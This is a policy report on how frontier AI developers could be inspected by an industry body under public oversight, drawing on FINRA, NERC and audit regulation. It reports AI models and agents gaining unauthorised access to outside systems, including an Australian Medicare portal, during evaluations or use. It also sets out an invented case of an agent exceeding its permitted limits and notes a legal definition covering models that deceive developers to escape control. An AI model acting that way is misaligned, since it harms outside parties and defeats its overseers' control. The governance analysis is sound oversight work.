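# Industry Inspection of Frontier AI Developers Under Public Oversight

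## What it means to delegate inspection and keep reserved powers

In delegated inspection, a government leaves the routine examination of companies to a private or industry-run body, overseen by a public authority. The delegated body keeps the list of companies, sends the inspectors and issues the certificates. The public authority is accountable for the result, so it holds reserved powers to approve the body's rules, repeat an inspection, overturn a decision or take the work back. Finance, auditing and shipping have long used versions of this arrangement. In 2026 American officials and AI companies began to discuss one for the developers of the most capable AI systems, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan a standards authority of their own (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

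American law does little of this so far. In *United States*, a survey of the field, the lawyer Tam lists a California transparency act in force since January 2026, a New York act that takes effect in January 2027 and an Illinois requirement for annual independent audits from 2028. Federal measures remain largely voluntary. Developers have also made public commitments, but the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* points out that no agency is clearly responsible for judging whether they keep them, and that no one has defined when a company has failed to do so.

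### Basic terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at the leading edge of capability, such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Definitions of that edge differ, so a company can be covered by one law but not another. California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), uses computing power and defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A "large" frontier developer under the act also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use performance and include general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest a spending test, with $1 billion a year on AI research and development as an illustrative figure.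 The Center for Data Innovation notes that the EU's AI Act refers to the most advanced models but sets no fixed figure in its definition.

A safety framework is a document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. One example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety tests to capability thresholds. These tests are called model evaluations, and they measure what a model can do or tends to do. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, have evaluated models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers then fixed safety problems the tests had exposed.

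Registration means entry on a list that a developer must be on in order to operate, and from which an authority can strike it. Under California's definition, a company has the duties once it crosses the computing threshold, whether or not it is on a list or any official knows it has crossed. Compulsory membership of an industry body would come closer to registration. A design in Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, includes such membership and would bind every frontier developer to the rules of a self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry funds and partly governs.

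Inspection is the examination of a developer's models, records, staff and safeguards by someone with a right of access. The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026) describes how Anthropic gave six outside researchers the same access to its internal systems and safety practices as an employee has. This came close to inspection, but the researchers had no right to that access because the company chose to grant it. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy observe that outsiders now get access at a company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement, one release at a time.

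Certification is a formal statement, with a scope and an expiry date, that a company or product met a stated standard. Anthropic holds an external "responsible AI" certification, obtained after a third-party audit. The expiry date matters more for frontier AI than in most industries because developers constantly change their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

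### Why inspect the developer as well as the model

An inspector who only tests the finished model, however thoroughly, will miss much of the risk, which lies in how the developer operates. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that guards an important algorithmic secret so badly that a foreign adversary steals it and builds powerful models of its own. They also imagine one that fails to vet its staff, so that an insider sabotages the systems its safety depends on.

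Some models are never released to the public. A developer might use one internally to trade on financial markets, and the risk would then depend partly on the staff and other systems around it. Or a developer might own two models, one a capable autonomous agent with no dangerous biological knowledge, the other much weaker but trained on such knowledge. Each could look acceptable alone, but the danger would come from using them together. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about the whole organisation from a test of one part.

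Ball and Ramakrishnan support their case by comparing banks with drugs. A lapse in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a pill that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does next. They liken frontier AI to banking, since a developer keeps running and altering its systems after release. The contrast is a little too neat, because drug regulators inspect factories as well as approving products, but this strengthens the argument for examining the company.

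California's act already has this wider scope. A large developer's framework must cover the internal use of its models and the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it.

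Incident records deserve an inspector's attention because they can reveal problems that test scores don't show. According to The Korea Times, Anthropic has reported four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. An inspector who read only the scores from those evaluations would learn how capable the models were but might never ask whether the test environment had contained them.

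This breadth makes the inspector's own security a concern. A body with access to unreleased models at every frontier company would become one of the world's most valuable targets for espionage, according to the Council on Foreign Relations paper.

### Four ways to arrange it

The main arrangements differ in who does four jobs.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who inspects | Who punishes | Who can overrule |
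|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary self-regulation | The developer | Its own staff, and any guests it invites | Nobody outside the company | The developer's management |
| Audit bought by the developer | Developer and auditor agree the scope, often around a published standard | An auditor that the developer chooses and pays | Nobody directly; the auditor can refuse a clean report | Nobody; the developer can disregard the findings |
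| Delegation with reserved powers | The delegated body, subject to the overseer's approval | The delegated body; the overseer can re-inspect | The delegated body, or the overseer if the body fails to | The public overseer, then the courts |
| Direct public inspection | The legislature and a public agency | The agency's inspectors | The agency or the courts | The courts |

Under voluntary self-regulation, a developer can change its safety promises without anyone else's agreement. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, claims in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that all three of the top developers have retreated from their own safety promises, or found ways round them, in the past two years. ARI campaigns for binding law and so has an interest in making this claim, but the weakness it describes follows from letting developers write their own promises.

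An audit that a developer buys adds a useful outside judgement. But developers usually grant access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and Brundage and colleagues find that developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. A legal duty to commission an audit, such as the one coming in Illinois, stops developers from going without one, but it doesn't necessarily determine who picks the auditor or who acts on a bad report.

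Under delegation, the private body's decisions have legal force. As Lawfare explains, the rules of a self-regulatory organisation bind its members as law, and the organisation enforces them directly. A member that objects can appeal to the supervising agency and then to a federal court. Most of the AI proposals cite FINRA, which regulates American brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission, as their model.

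Direct public inspection has supporters inside the industry. According to TechCentral, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in June 2026 for a federal agency resembling the Federal Aviation Administration, with statutory power to block unsafe models. That same month, with no inspection system in place, the US commerce secretary put two new Anthropic models under export controls days after their launch, and the company had to disable them worldwide. It restored access two weeks later, after a negotiation that it said had no rules or protocol. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites two legal scholars who call this kind of action "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent and less stable than a statute.

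The episode helps distinguish a reserved power from the broad powers a government can nearly always use to stop a company. TechCentral notes that a new standards body would leave one such set, the export-control powers, in place. A reserved power is narrower and more useful because the law names in advance who holds it, what may trigger it and how the company can contest it.

### Enforced self-regulation

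The idea of enforced self-regulation gives the clearest account of how delegation differs from an industry judging its own conduct, which it can superficially resemble. Braithwaite (1982) proposed the idea in *Enforced Self-Regulation* as a strategy against corporate crime, and Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) developed it further in *Responsive Regulation*.

Under their scheme, the government compels each company to write safety rules that fit its own circumstances. A public agency approves the rules or sends them back as too weak, and citizens' groups can comment before it decides. The company then sets up an independent internal group to inspect its operations and enforce the rules. Government inspectors spend most of their time checking that this group is independent and tough enough. If management overrules the group, the company's compliance director must tell the agency, and failing to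 do so is a crime. It is also illegal for the company to break its approved rules.

The word "enforced" therefore has two senses, neither of which applies to self-policing. The state requires the company to regulate itself, and it can enforce the rules the company wrote.

One reason Ayres and Braithwaite wanted private inspectors was that governments cannot afford enough of their own. They cite the American securities industry, where the National Association of Securities Dealers inspected 45 percent of its members in 1968, while the Securities and Exchange Commission inspected 5.5 percent of the dealers outside the association in 1969. At an Australian drug plant that Braithwaite visited, three company inspectors arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for more than a week. The health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew the date. These figures don't show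 what the inspections achieved, and a single plant proves little, but they make it plausible that insiders can inspect more thoroughly than officials.

According to the two authors, a voluntary programme stops violations that cost the company money and many that neither cost nor earn it anything. It may even stop a few profitable ones for the sake of staff discipline. They expect management will often ignore recommendations that would cost more than that, such as delaying the release of a new AI model.

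Their model concerns single firms, so it does not fully apply to an industry inspector. They call industry-wide self-regulation under some government oversight or approval "coregulation", though they treat the two models as equivalent middle courses between leaving firms alone and regulating them directly. The two tests implied by the word "enforced" still apply. A delegated inspector differs from a club if a developer cannot opt out and if a public authority can act on a breach when the inspector will not.

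California's act passes part of this test. It requires a large developer to write and follow a safety framework, and it sets civil penalties for violations. But no agency has to approve the framework first, and the act creates no inspector to check whether the developer follows it.

### An invented case

Suppose a developer is 30 days from the planned release of a new AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. An industry inspector gives the agent 100 test tasks, each with written limits on what it may access or change. In 3 of the 100 runs, the agent exceeds those limits.

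The 30 days are realistic. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that developers submit models to a standards body up to 30 days before release. The finding is awkward, as real findings tend to be. Nobody has come to harm, and the developer can say that the tests were artificial or that a fix is nearly ready. The true rate is also uncertain, since 3 oversteps in 100 runs give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.6 to 8.5 percent. If the rate is 3 percent and customers give the agent 10,000 similar tasks a day, it will overstep about 300 times a day.

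Under voluntary self-regulation, the developer's management decides what to do with this result. A hired auditor could put it in a report, which the developer might not publish. A public agency could hold the release if a statute gave it that power.

California's act would probably not treat the three runs as a critical safety incident. Its definition covers deaths and injuries, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and a model that deceives its developer to escape control in a way that raises catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it is exempt. An agent that openly exceeds its limits in a test and hurts nobody fits none of these categories. If the developer's own framework promised to delay a release after such a result, releasing the model anyway would violate the act, but the penalty would come after the release.

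Under delegation, the industry inspector has the finding first and may hesitate to delay a company that helps pay for the inspections. This raises the questions of who may act on the finding before the 30 days run out, and who acts if the inspector does not.

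## Choosing which functions to delegate

An industry inspector who finds that an AI agent exceeded its limits in 3 of 100 test runs has done two jobs, running the tests and judging the results. Delaying the release is a third job, which a different body could do. A government that sets up an inspection system has six functions to assign: writing standards, registering developers, inspecting them, certifying them, investigating incidents and punishing breaches. The case for using an industry body is much stronger for some of these functions than for others.

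### Criteria for choosing

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) worked out a method for deciding who should audit advanced AI. They compared nine auditing regimes, eight of them American, including those for aircraft, medical software, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. For each regime they asked who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

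Their method begins with how much harm outsiders could suffer, how uncertain the risk is, how much it costs to verify a company's claims and how sensitive the information is. When these are high, independence matters most, and a public body or an auditor it appoints should do the work. Otherwise efficiency matters more, and private auditors have the advantage if there are many audits to do. A company should pick its own auditor only where the risks are familiar and the tests are standard.

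The researchers scored each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on these four factors and a few related ones, such as market concentration. Accounting averaged 1.43, aviation 2.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66. Advanced AI could score anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86, partly because people disagree about its dangers. That range is too wide to be conclusive, but later events point towards its upper end. *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (Mayger, 2026) reported that OpenAI models broke into the systems of outside companies and an Australian government website in 2026.

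Stein and colleagues propose that public bodies run the tests for the gravest risks that require access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public oversight would examine a developer's governance and most of its security. They could also run some "black-box" tests, which use only a model's inputs and outputs.

The study did not measure whether any of the nine regimes works well, so the common practice it describes may not be good practice. It also leaves most security audits to the private market because they rarely reveal anything harmful, yet elsewhere it calls them sensitive for national security reasons. A list of the weak points in a developer's defences would help a thief, so security inspections probably need dividing too.

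### Writing standards

Developers hold much of the relevant knowledge. ARI accepts this and asks only that they not set safety standards alone. Their engineers could also help devise the evaluation methods that are still missing. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules relies on evaluation methods that do not yet exist.

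But setting a standard means deciding both how to measure a danger and how much of it to accept. Engineers have no special right to decide how much risk other people should bear, and their employers profit from looser limits. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* supports dividing the work this way, with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and other agencies defining acceptable risk and independent verifiers running the tests.

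Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would give the whole job to government. Her framework, published on 7 October 2026, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm, according to MeriTalk. Splitting the work between industry and government looks more practical. An industry body could design the 100 tasks for the agent, and a public authority would decide whether 3 failures are too many.

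### Registration

Keeping a list of companies is mostly clerical work. An industry body can do it cheaply, and its members may know who is training a large model before an official does. However, there are so few frontier developers that delegating this work saves little money.

The difficult decisions are whether to refuse an applicant or remove a member. Existing members could keep out a competitor by demanding paperwork that only a large company can afford. The public overseer should therefore make those decisions itself, or at least hear appeals, even if the industry body keeps the list.

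### Routine inspection

The case for delegating to industry is strongest for inspection. A private body can offer salaries closer to those developers pay, hire quickly and send inspectors often. It can also recruit people who have built similar systems and know where to look for problems. But an inspector who depends on developers for fees or a future job has a reason to be lenient.

When a test concerns weapons, expertise becomes a reason for government to lead it. Developers know their models, but governments employ many of the people who know most about nuclear security and biodefence, and much of what they know is secret. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*, Cantwell calls for federal experts, including those at the National Laboratories, to lead the testing of frontier models. Such tests can be dangerous because the results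 may show people how to misuse a model. The test questions also lose their value if they leak into training data.

An industry inspector could check staff vetting, records of changes to models and compliance with a safety framework. It could also test the models' ordinary behaviour from the outside. Public testers, or security-cleared people they appoint, should handle the weapons tests.

### Certification

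A certificate lets customers and insurers rely on somebody else's inspection. An industry body could renew certificates quickly, which matters for models that developers keep changing. But all its members gain if certificates are easy to get.

Under American rules for radio devices, as Stein and colleagues describe them, private auditors collect and judge the evidence on each device, and the public body judges only the auditors. Private certification makes sense here because the devices are numerous, their potential harm is fairly low and the tests are well established. These reasons don't apply to frontier models, which are few, could cause greater harm and lack well-established tests.

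A private inspector could certify that a developer followed its written procedures, because another inspector can check the same records. Certifying that a model is safe enough to release is a much larger claim, and there are no agreed tests to support it. Under *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, licensed private assessors would nonetheless judge whether the largest developers' safeguards are adequate against catastrophic risk.

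### Incident investigation

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent took information without authorisation from the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, according to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*. The prime minister's department then led a multi-agency review that produced 18 recommendations, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The government has not released the full review, and the prime minister suggested this was for national security, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

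An industry investigator would have struggled with this case because the victim was outside the industry, some of the evidence was on government computers, and OpenAI would probably have been one of the investigator's own members.

A near miss harms nobody, and other companies can learn from it. Engineers will probably speak more freely to a body that cannot prosecute their employer. The Australian review recommended exploring "limited use" protections, which would restrict how an enforcement agency can use information that a company volunteers. With such protections in place, an industry body could collect reports of near misses while a public investigator handled any incident with an outside victim.

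### Punishment

An industry body can handle late reports and missing records with warnings and modest fines, probably faster than a court could. Serious punishment is harder to delegate, because companies that may later face punishment themselves have a reason to go easy on one another, and occasionally they have a reason to be harsh with a rival.

According to TechCentral, Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, has said that comparable international standards bodies worked because breaking their rules carried real penalties. Only the state can impose the most severe penalties. The Australian review suggested making it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to stop its model from doing harm. The public overseer should also hold the power to halt a release, because a halt can cost a company a great deal and needs a clear legal basis and a right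 of appeal.

### The example of company auditing

Britain and the United States have both had to divide these functions for company auditing, in which private firms audit companies' accounts and another body inspects the audit firms. The inspection of audit firms is the closer parallel to industry inspection of AI developers, because the accountancy profession has inspected its own members and in places still does.

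In Britain, the Statutory Auditors and Third Country Auditors Regulations 2016 make the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) responsible for the second layer, but let it delegate tasks to professional bodies such as the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW). These bodies register audit firms and inspect much of their work. The FRC itself inspects audits of "public-interest entities", chiefly listed companies, banks and insurers, and it can take back delegated tasks. In 2022 it took over registering the firms that audit these entities.

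American accounting firms used to review one another's work under a programme the profession ran. After the scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The PCAOB is legally a private non-profit corporation, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints its board, and only two of the five members may be or have been certified public accountants. Congress therefore ended the profession's control of these inspections without making the inspectors civil servants. Firms that audit unlisted companies still review one another's work.

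| Function | UK, public-interest entities | UK, most other companies | US, listed companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing auditing standards | FRC | FRC | PCAOB, with SEC approval |
| Registering audit firms | FRC, as well as a professional body | Professional body | PCAOB |
| Inspecting audit firms | FRC | Professional body | PCAOB |
| Investigating and punishing | FRC | Professional body, unless the FRC takes the case | PCAOB or SEC |

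The British boundary for direct public inspection of audits has caused trouble. BHS, a department store chain, was privately owned when it collapsed in 2016. Its failure and that of the construction company Carillion in 2018 led to plans for reform. A planned bill would have reclassified some large private companies as public-interest entities, bringing more audits under direct public inspection (Grogan-Fenn, 2026, *Regulation Regression*).

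The government dropped the bill in January 2026. Ministers cited the cost to business, improvements in auditing since 2018 and a lack of parliamentary time, according to the Solicitors Journal's *Government scraps audit reform*. They still intend to put the FRC on a full statutory footing, which its chief executive said would address gaps in its powers to gather information. A delegated body may want a stronger overseer. The ICAEW, which does delegated work for the FRC, was disappointed by the decision, and its chief executive had wanted the regulator to have "all the tools it needs", as quoted in City AM's *Labour scraps Audit Reform Bill to ‘avoid’ costs on firms*.

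A body outside the civil service can pay well only as long as its overseer allows it. In the United States, the PCAOB has kept its powers, but the SEC (2026) approved a 2026 budget of $362.1 million, a cut of 9.4 percent, and reduced the chair's pay by 52 percent.

The SEC also began hiring for its own group to pursue auditors, which the National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) describes as a possible sign that enforcement was moving to the SEC. The SEC's chief accountant had observed that audit firms drag out PCAOB cases because the law keeps the cases confidential until they end. The PCAOB is still active in enforcement, however, and created five specialist enforcement units in November, according to Prickett's *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct* (2026).

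Inspection results have improved in both countries. *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reports progress across a broad range of American firms in 2025. In City AM's *Regulator unveils major overhaul to its audit supervision*, the FRC's chief executive describes a steady rise in quality at Britain's largest firms. This is weak evidence that public inspection improves audits, because the regulators are reporting on firms they supervise and no comparable group went without inspection.

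The two countries do not let accountants inspect the auditors of their biggest companies. Stein and colleagues give advanced AI a higher score than accounting, even at the lowest score they give AI, so AI developers can hardly expect to inspect one another without close public control. The example does not count against private inspectors in general, since independent audit firms still check the accounts in both countries.

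### The case for public inspection

Several politicians and governments would keep more of the work in public hands. Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block unsafe models. Tests would be mandatory for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the others. A public agency could run these tests, but so could private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The Federal Aviation Administration itself lets manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work.

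Representative Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models and has said that private audits alone are not enough, according to the newsletter Amuse on X. The newsletter also raises concerns about a shortage of private assessors, comparing it to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and each appointment takes nine months. A government agency could develop the same queue, and developers would have no other inspector to use. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would also rely on an agency, requiring developers to submit powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

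The European Union already has a power of this kind. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model when the information it has gathered is insufficient to assess compliance, or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can request access to the model, including its source code. These experts may come from outside government, but they act for the Commission, unlike ordinary auditors, whose client is the developer.

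Australia announced its own plan on 10 November 2026. A new regulator would enforce six duties on frontier developers, including security controls, independent evaluation and rapid reporting of incidents. Officials said the AI Safety Institute, a public body, would carry out the evaluations. There is no draft law yet, and Piper Alderman's list of open questions includes what counts as a frontier company and what the evaluations would cover. Information Age reported that the Australian Computer Society asked where the skilled people would come from.

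Some proposals combine public and private work. Cantwell's framework includes continuous testing by government and independent experts, as well as independent audits before release. According to the Cato Institute, a June 2026 draft bill would require independent validation of developers' transparency reports and pay for government experts who could check the auditors' results. The CHRO Association's *Trump administration reverses course increasing oversight of AI* reports that CAISI already has agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, so the government would have existing arrangements to build on.

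Secrecy and conflict of interest are the best reasons for public inspection, but the risk of political abuse may be the best reason against it. After the export-control order against Anthropic in June 2026, the R Street Institute, a think tank, warned that officials could use the same tool against any company that "becomes inconvenient", TechCentral reported. For this reason, Amodei wants the law to guard against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Creating an industry inspector would not by itself remove officials' export-control powers.

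### What remains to delegate

Audit regulators mainly divide the work by the kind of company being audited. The public body takes the most important companies and leaves many of the rest to the profession. In frontier AI, that rule would leave an industry body with nothing to do, since every frontier developer is a high-stakes case. Dividing the work by task instead would give it a role.

Stein and colleagues estimate that testing for a single threat could take up to a dozen people. If separate teams of twelve simultaneously tested six developers for each of Amodei's four dangers, the government would need 288 testers. That figure is illustrative, but it fits the researchers' estimate that a country such as the United States might need hundreds of staff, a number that a rich country could afford.

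Someone other than those testers would still have to do the routine work of checking whether a developer vets its staff, records changes to its models, fixes faults as promised, and follows its safety framework when it uses a model internally. This work goes on all year at every developer and usually involves fewer secrets. An industry body could do it and could probably visit more often than officials would.

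By contrast, Demis Hassabis's plan would have an industry-funded body test models for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities, according to TechCentral. Delegation is hardest to justify for these tests because they combine severe potential harm, uncertain science and sensitive information. He proposes a board with an independent majority, which would reduce the conflict of interest but would not give the body security clearances or legal powers.

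Routine inspection can also turn up serious problems, since a log of small faults may contain the first sign of a large one. The industry inspector would see that sign before the overseer did, so the inspector needs a duty to report it at once, and the overseer needs its own access to the records. In the case of the overstepping agent, the inspector would report the 3 failures on the day it found them, and the overseer would decide whether the release could go ahead. To make that decision, the overseer must already have the legal power to stop the release before the 30 days run out.

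## Writing the overseer's reserved powers

The power to stop a release is one of the strongest a legislature can give a public overseer, but most of the overseer's work would rely on milder powers, such as reading the industry body's reports or rejecting a weak rule. For each power, a statute needs to specify what triggers it, how long the overseer has to act, what it must prove and what happens if it does nothing. Drafters can easily neglect the last of these, but an overseer may well fail to act if it is short of staff, divided or wary of a powerful company.

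Two American statutes show how legislators have handled these details. One has the SEC supervise FINRA, which regulates brokers, and the other has the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) supervise the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a private body that writes and enforces standards to prevent blackouts on the high-voltage grid.

AI policymakers have shown more interest in the SEC model. In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering an AI regulator that would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), though the SEC's role remained unclear. Le360 (2026), a Moroccan news site, reported that even a body the industry set up itself would need a law, partly to protect its members from antitrust claims. It quoted Andrew Tuch, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis,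 who stressed that FINRA can design its own rules but the SEC must approve them.

### Nine powers, from mildest to strongest

The SEC's powers in the table below come from the Securities Exchange Act, mainly section 19, codified in the U.S. Code as *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*. FERC's come from section 215 of the Federal Power Act and its own regulations, *Rules Concerning Certification of the Electric Reliability Organization* (2006), in the Code of Federal Regulations. Where a row names only one agency, the other has no exact equivalent in these provisions.

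| Power | Trigger | Time limit | What the overseer must find | If the overseer does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Receive reports | A standing duty on the body | The overseer's rules set it | Nothing | The body must still report |
| 2. Examine the body | The overseer's own choice | None | SEC: an examination serves the public interest | Problems may stay hidden |
| 3. Approve or reject its rules | The body files a rule | SEC: 45 days, or up to 240 with a hearing and extensions. FERC: none | SEC: the rule is consistent with the statute. FERC: the standard is reasonable, fair and in the public interest | SEC: the rule takes effect. FERC: the standard does not |
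| 4. Amend its rules | SEC: its own initiative | None | The change is necessary or appropriate | The old rule continues |
| 5. Order it to make a rule | FERC: its own initiative or a complaint | FERC can set the body a deadline | A standard on the matter is appropriate | No new standard appears |
| 6. Review its punishments | An appeal, or the overseer's own initiative | 30 days to appeal; FERC then normally has 60 days to act | SEC: the facts and the rules support the punishment. FERC: no stated test | The punishment stands |
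| 7. Act directly against a firm | SEC: a wilful violation. FERC: a violation, past or imminent | None, but a hearing comes first | The violation happened or, for FERC, is about to happen | The firm carries on |
| 8. Remove its officers | SEC: a wilful violation, abuse of authority or unexcused failure to enforce | None, but a hearing comes first | The misconduct or failure happened | The officers stay |
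| 9. Withdraw recognition | The body breaks the law or fails to do its job | None, but a hearing comes first | SEC: the breach or failure happened. FERC: withdrawal is necessary and appropriate to secure compliance | The body keeps its role |

The ranking is approximate, since a large amendment to a rule, for example, can intrude more than an order to write a new one. But the stronger powers are generally slower to use. The SEC can examine FINRA at any time without suspecting it of anything, whereas it normally needs a hearing and a finding of wilful wrongdoing to expel a broker. These safeguards protect companies from arbitrary treatment, but an overseer with 30 days to act could find that the powers it can use in time are too weak.

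Sections 19 and 215 list the facts that the agency must find, but neither names a standard of proof, such as "more likely than not". In *Steadman v. SEC* (1981), the Supreme Court held that a preponderance of the evidence is enough for SEC hearings on the record. An AI statute could avoid years of litigation by stating its own standard for each power.

### The SEC and FINRA

Under section 15A of the Securities Exchange Act, the SEC can register an association of brokers only if the association can enforce the law and its own rules against its members. The association must have fair disciplinary procedures, and its punishments must include fines, limits on a member's activities, suspension and expulsion. It must generally admit any registered broker, but the SEC can order it to turn away one with a disqualifying record, so the private body does not fully control who may join.

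Section 17 lets SEC staff examine the records of both FINRA and the brokers "at any time", according to the U.S. Code, so the SEC can re-inspect a firm that FINRA has already visited. FINRA must also hand over its report on any member if the SEC asks for it, but the SEC may not know there is anything to ask for.

To make a rule, FINRA files a proposal with the SEC and states the rule's purpose. The SEC publishes the proposal and invites comments. Within 45 days of publication, it must approve the rule, reject it or open proceedings to decide whether to reject it. It can take another 45 days if it publishes its reasons or FINRA agrees. If it opens proceedings, it must offer a chance for a hearing and decide within 180 days of publication, or 240 with an extension. If the SEC misses its deadline, the rule counts as approved.

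This default favours whoever wrote the rule. If an AI inspector proposed a limit on how often an agent may exceed its permissions and the overseer did not respond, the limit would come into force whether it was strict or lax.

A rule can take effect on the day FINRA files it, without the usual wait, if it interprets an existing rule, sets a fee or concerns only FINRA's own administration. Any other rule can take effect at once if the SEC considers this necessary to protect investors, keep markets orderly or safeguard funds. In both cases the SEC has 60 days to suspend the rule and open proceedings on it, but a suspension does not undo the effects the rule has already had.

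When FINRA punishes a member, it must promptly notify the SEC. The member has 30 days to ask for a review, and the SEC can also start one itself. The punishment applies in the meantime unless the SEC suspends it. The SEC must set the punishment aside if it finds that the facts or the rules do not support it. It can also reduce a punishment that is excessive or restricts competition unnecessarily.

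However, section 19 does not let the SEC increase a punishment on review, and it does not provide for review of a decision to punish nobody. The procedure therefore protects brokers from excessive punishment but does little to protect the public when FINRA is too lenient, and leniency is the greater concern for frontier AI.

The SEC has other remedies for leniency. It can suspend a broker from FINRA for up to 12 months or expel it. Under the U.S. Code's *Registration and regulation of brokers and dealers*, it can also restrict a broker's activities or revoke its registration. If FINRA has failed to enforce the rules and has no reasonable excuse, the SEC can censure FINRA, limit its operations, remove its officers, or suspend or revoke its registration.

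Revoking the registration of an association like FINRA would be drastic because somebody would still have to regulate the brokers. When the SEC suspends or revokes the registration of a clearing agency, which settles trades, it can ask a court to appoint a trustee to keep the agency running. This provision does not cover associations like FINRA. Registering a replacement could take 270 days after its application is published, or longer if the applicant agrees to a delay. An AI statute should name a temporary successor in advance.

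### FERC and NERC

Congress created the current system for overseeing the reliability of the electricity grid in 2005. Under section 215 of the Federal Power Act, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) can certify only one reliability organisation, which is the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). All users, owners and operators of the high-voltage grid must follow the NERC standards that FERC has approved.

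FERC can approve a standard that it finds "just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest". It must give due weight to NERC's technical expertise, but it may not defer to NERC on how a standard would affect competition. This exception would be worth copying for AI, where a technically sound standard could still keep out newcomers.

FERC has no deadline for deciding whether to approve a standard. A standard has no force until FERC approves it, so until then the old standard stays in place, or there is no standard if none existed before. FERC can also order NERC to submit a standard on a particular subject and, under the Code of Federal Regulations, can set a deadline for the submission.

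NERC can impose penalties, including limits on what an operator may do. It must first give the operator notice and a chance for a hearing, then file the penalty and the record of the case with FERC. The penalty takes effect no earlier than the 31st day after filing. The operator has 30 days to appeal. If nobody appeals and FERC does nothing, the penalty stands, whereas a standard cannot take effect until FERC approves it.

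On review, FERC can affirm, cancel or modify the penalty. Unlike the SEC's, FERC's power to modify is not expressly limited to reductions.

FERC can act without waiting for NERC. After notice and a chance for a hearing, it can penalise an operator that has broken a standard or "is about to" break one, or order it to comply. FERC is also likely to learn of problems early, because NERC must promptly report investigations and alleged violations. For the AI agent, this duty would cover the 3 failures only if they could amount to a breach of an approved standard, so an inspector could keep an alarming result to itself if no standard yet covered the subject.

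If NERC disobeys an order, FERC can fine it, or suspend or withdraw its certification after a chance for a hearing. Section 215 does not mention removing NERC's officers, but it lets FERC take any "necessary or appropriate" action against the organisation to secure compliance.

### Rewriting a rule or sending it back

The two systems differ most in what the overseer can do about a rule it dislikes. The SEC can add to the rule, delete parts of it or abolish it, whereas FERC can only send a standard back.

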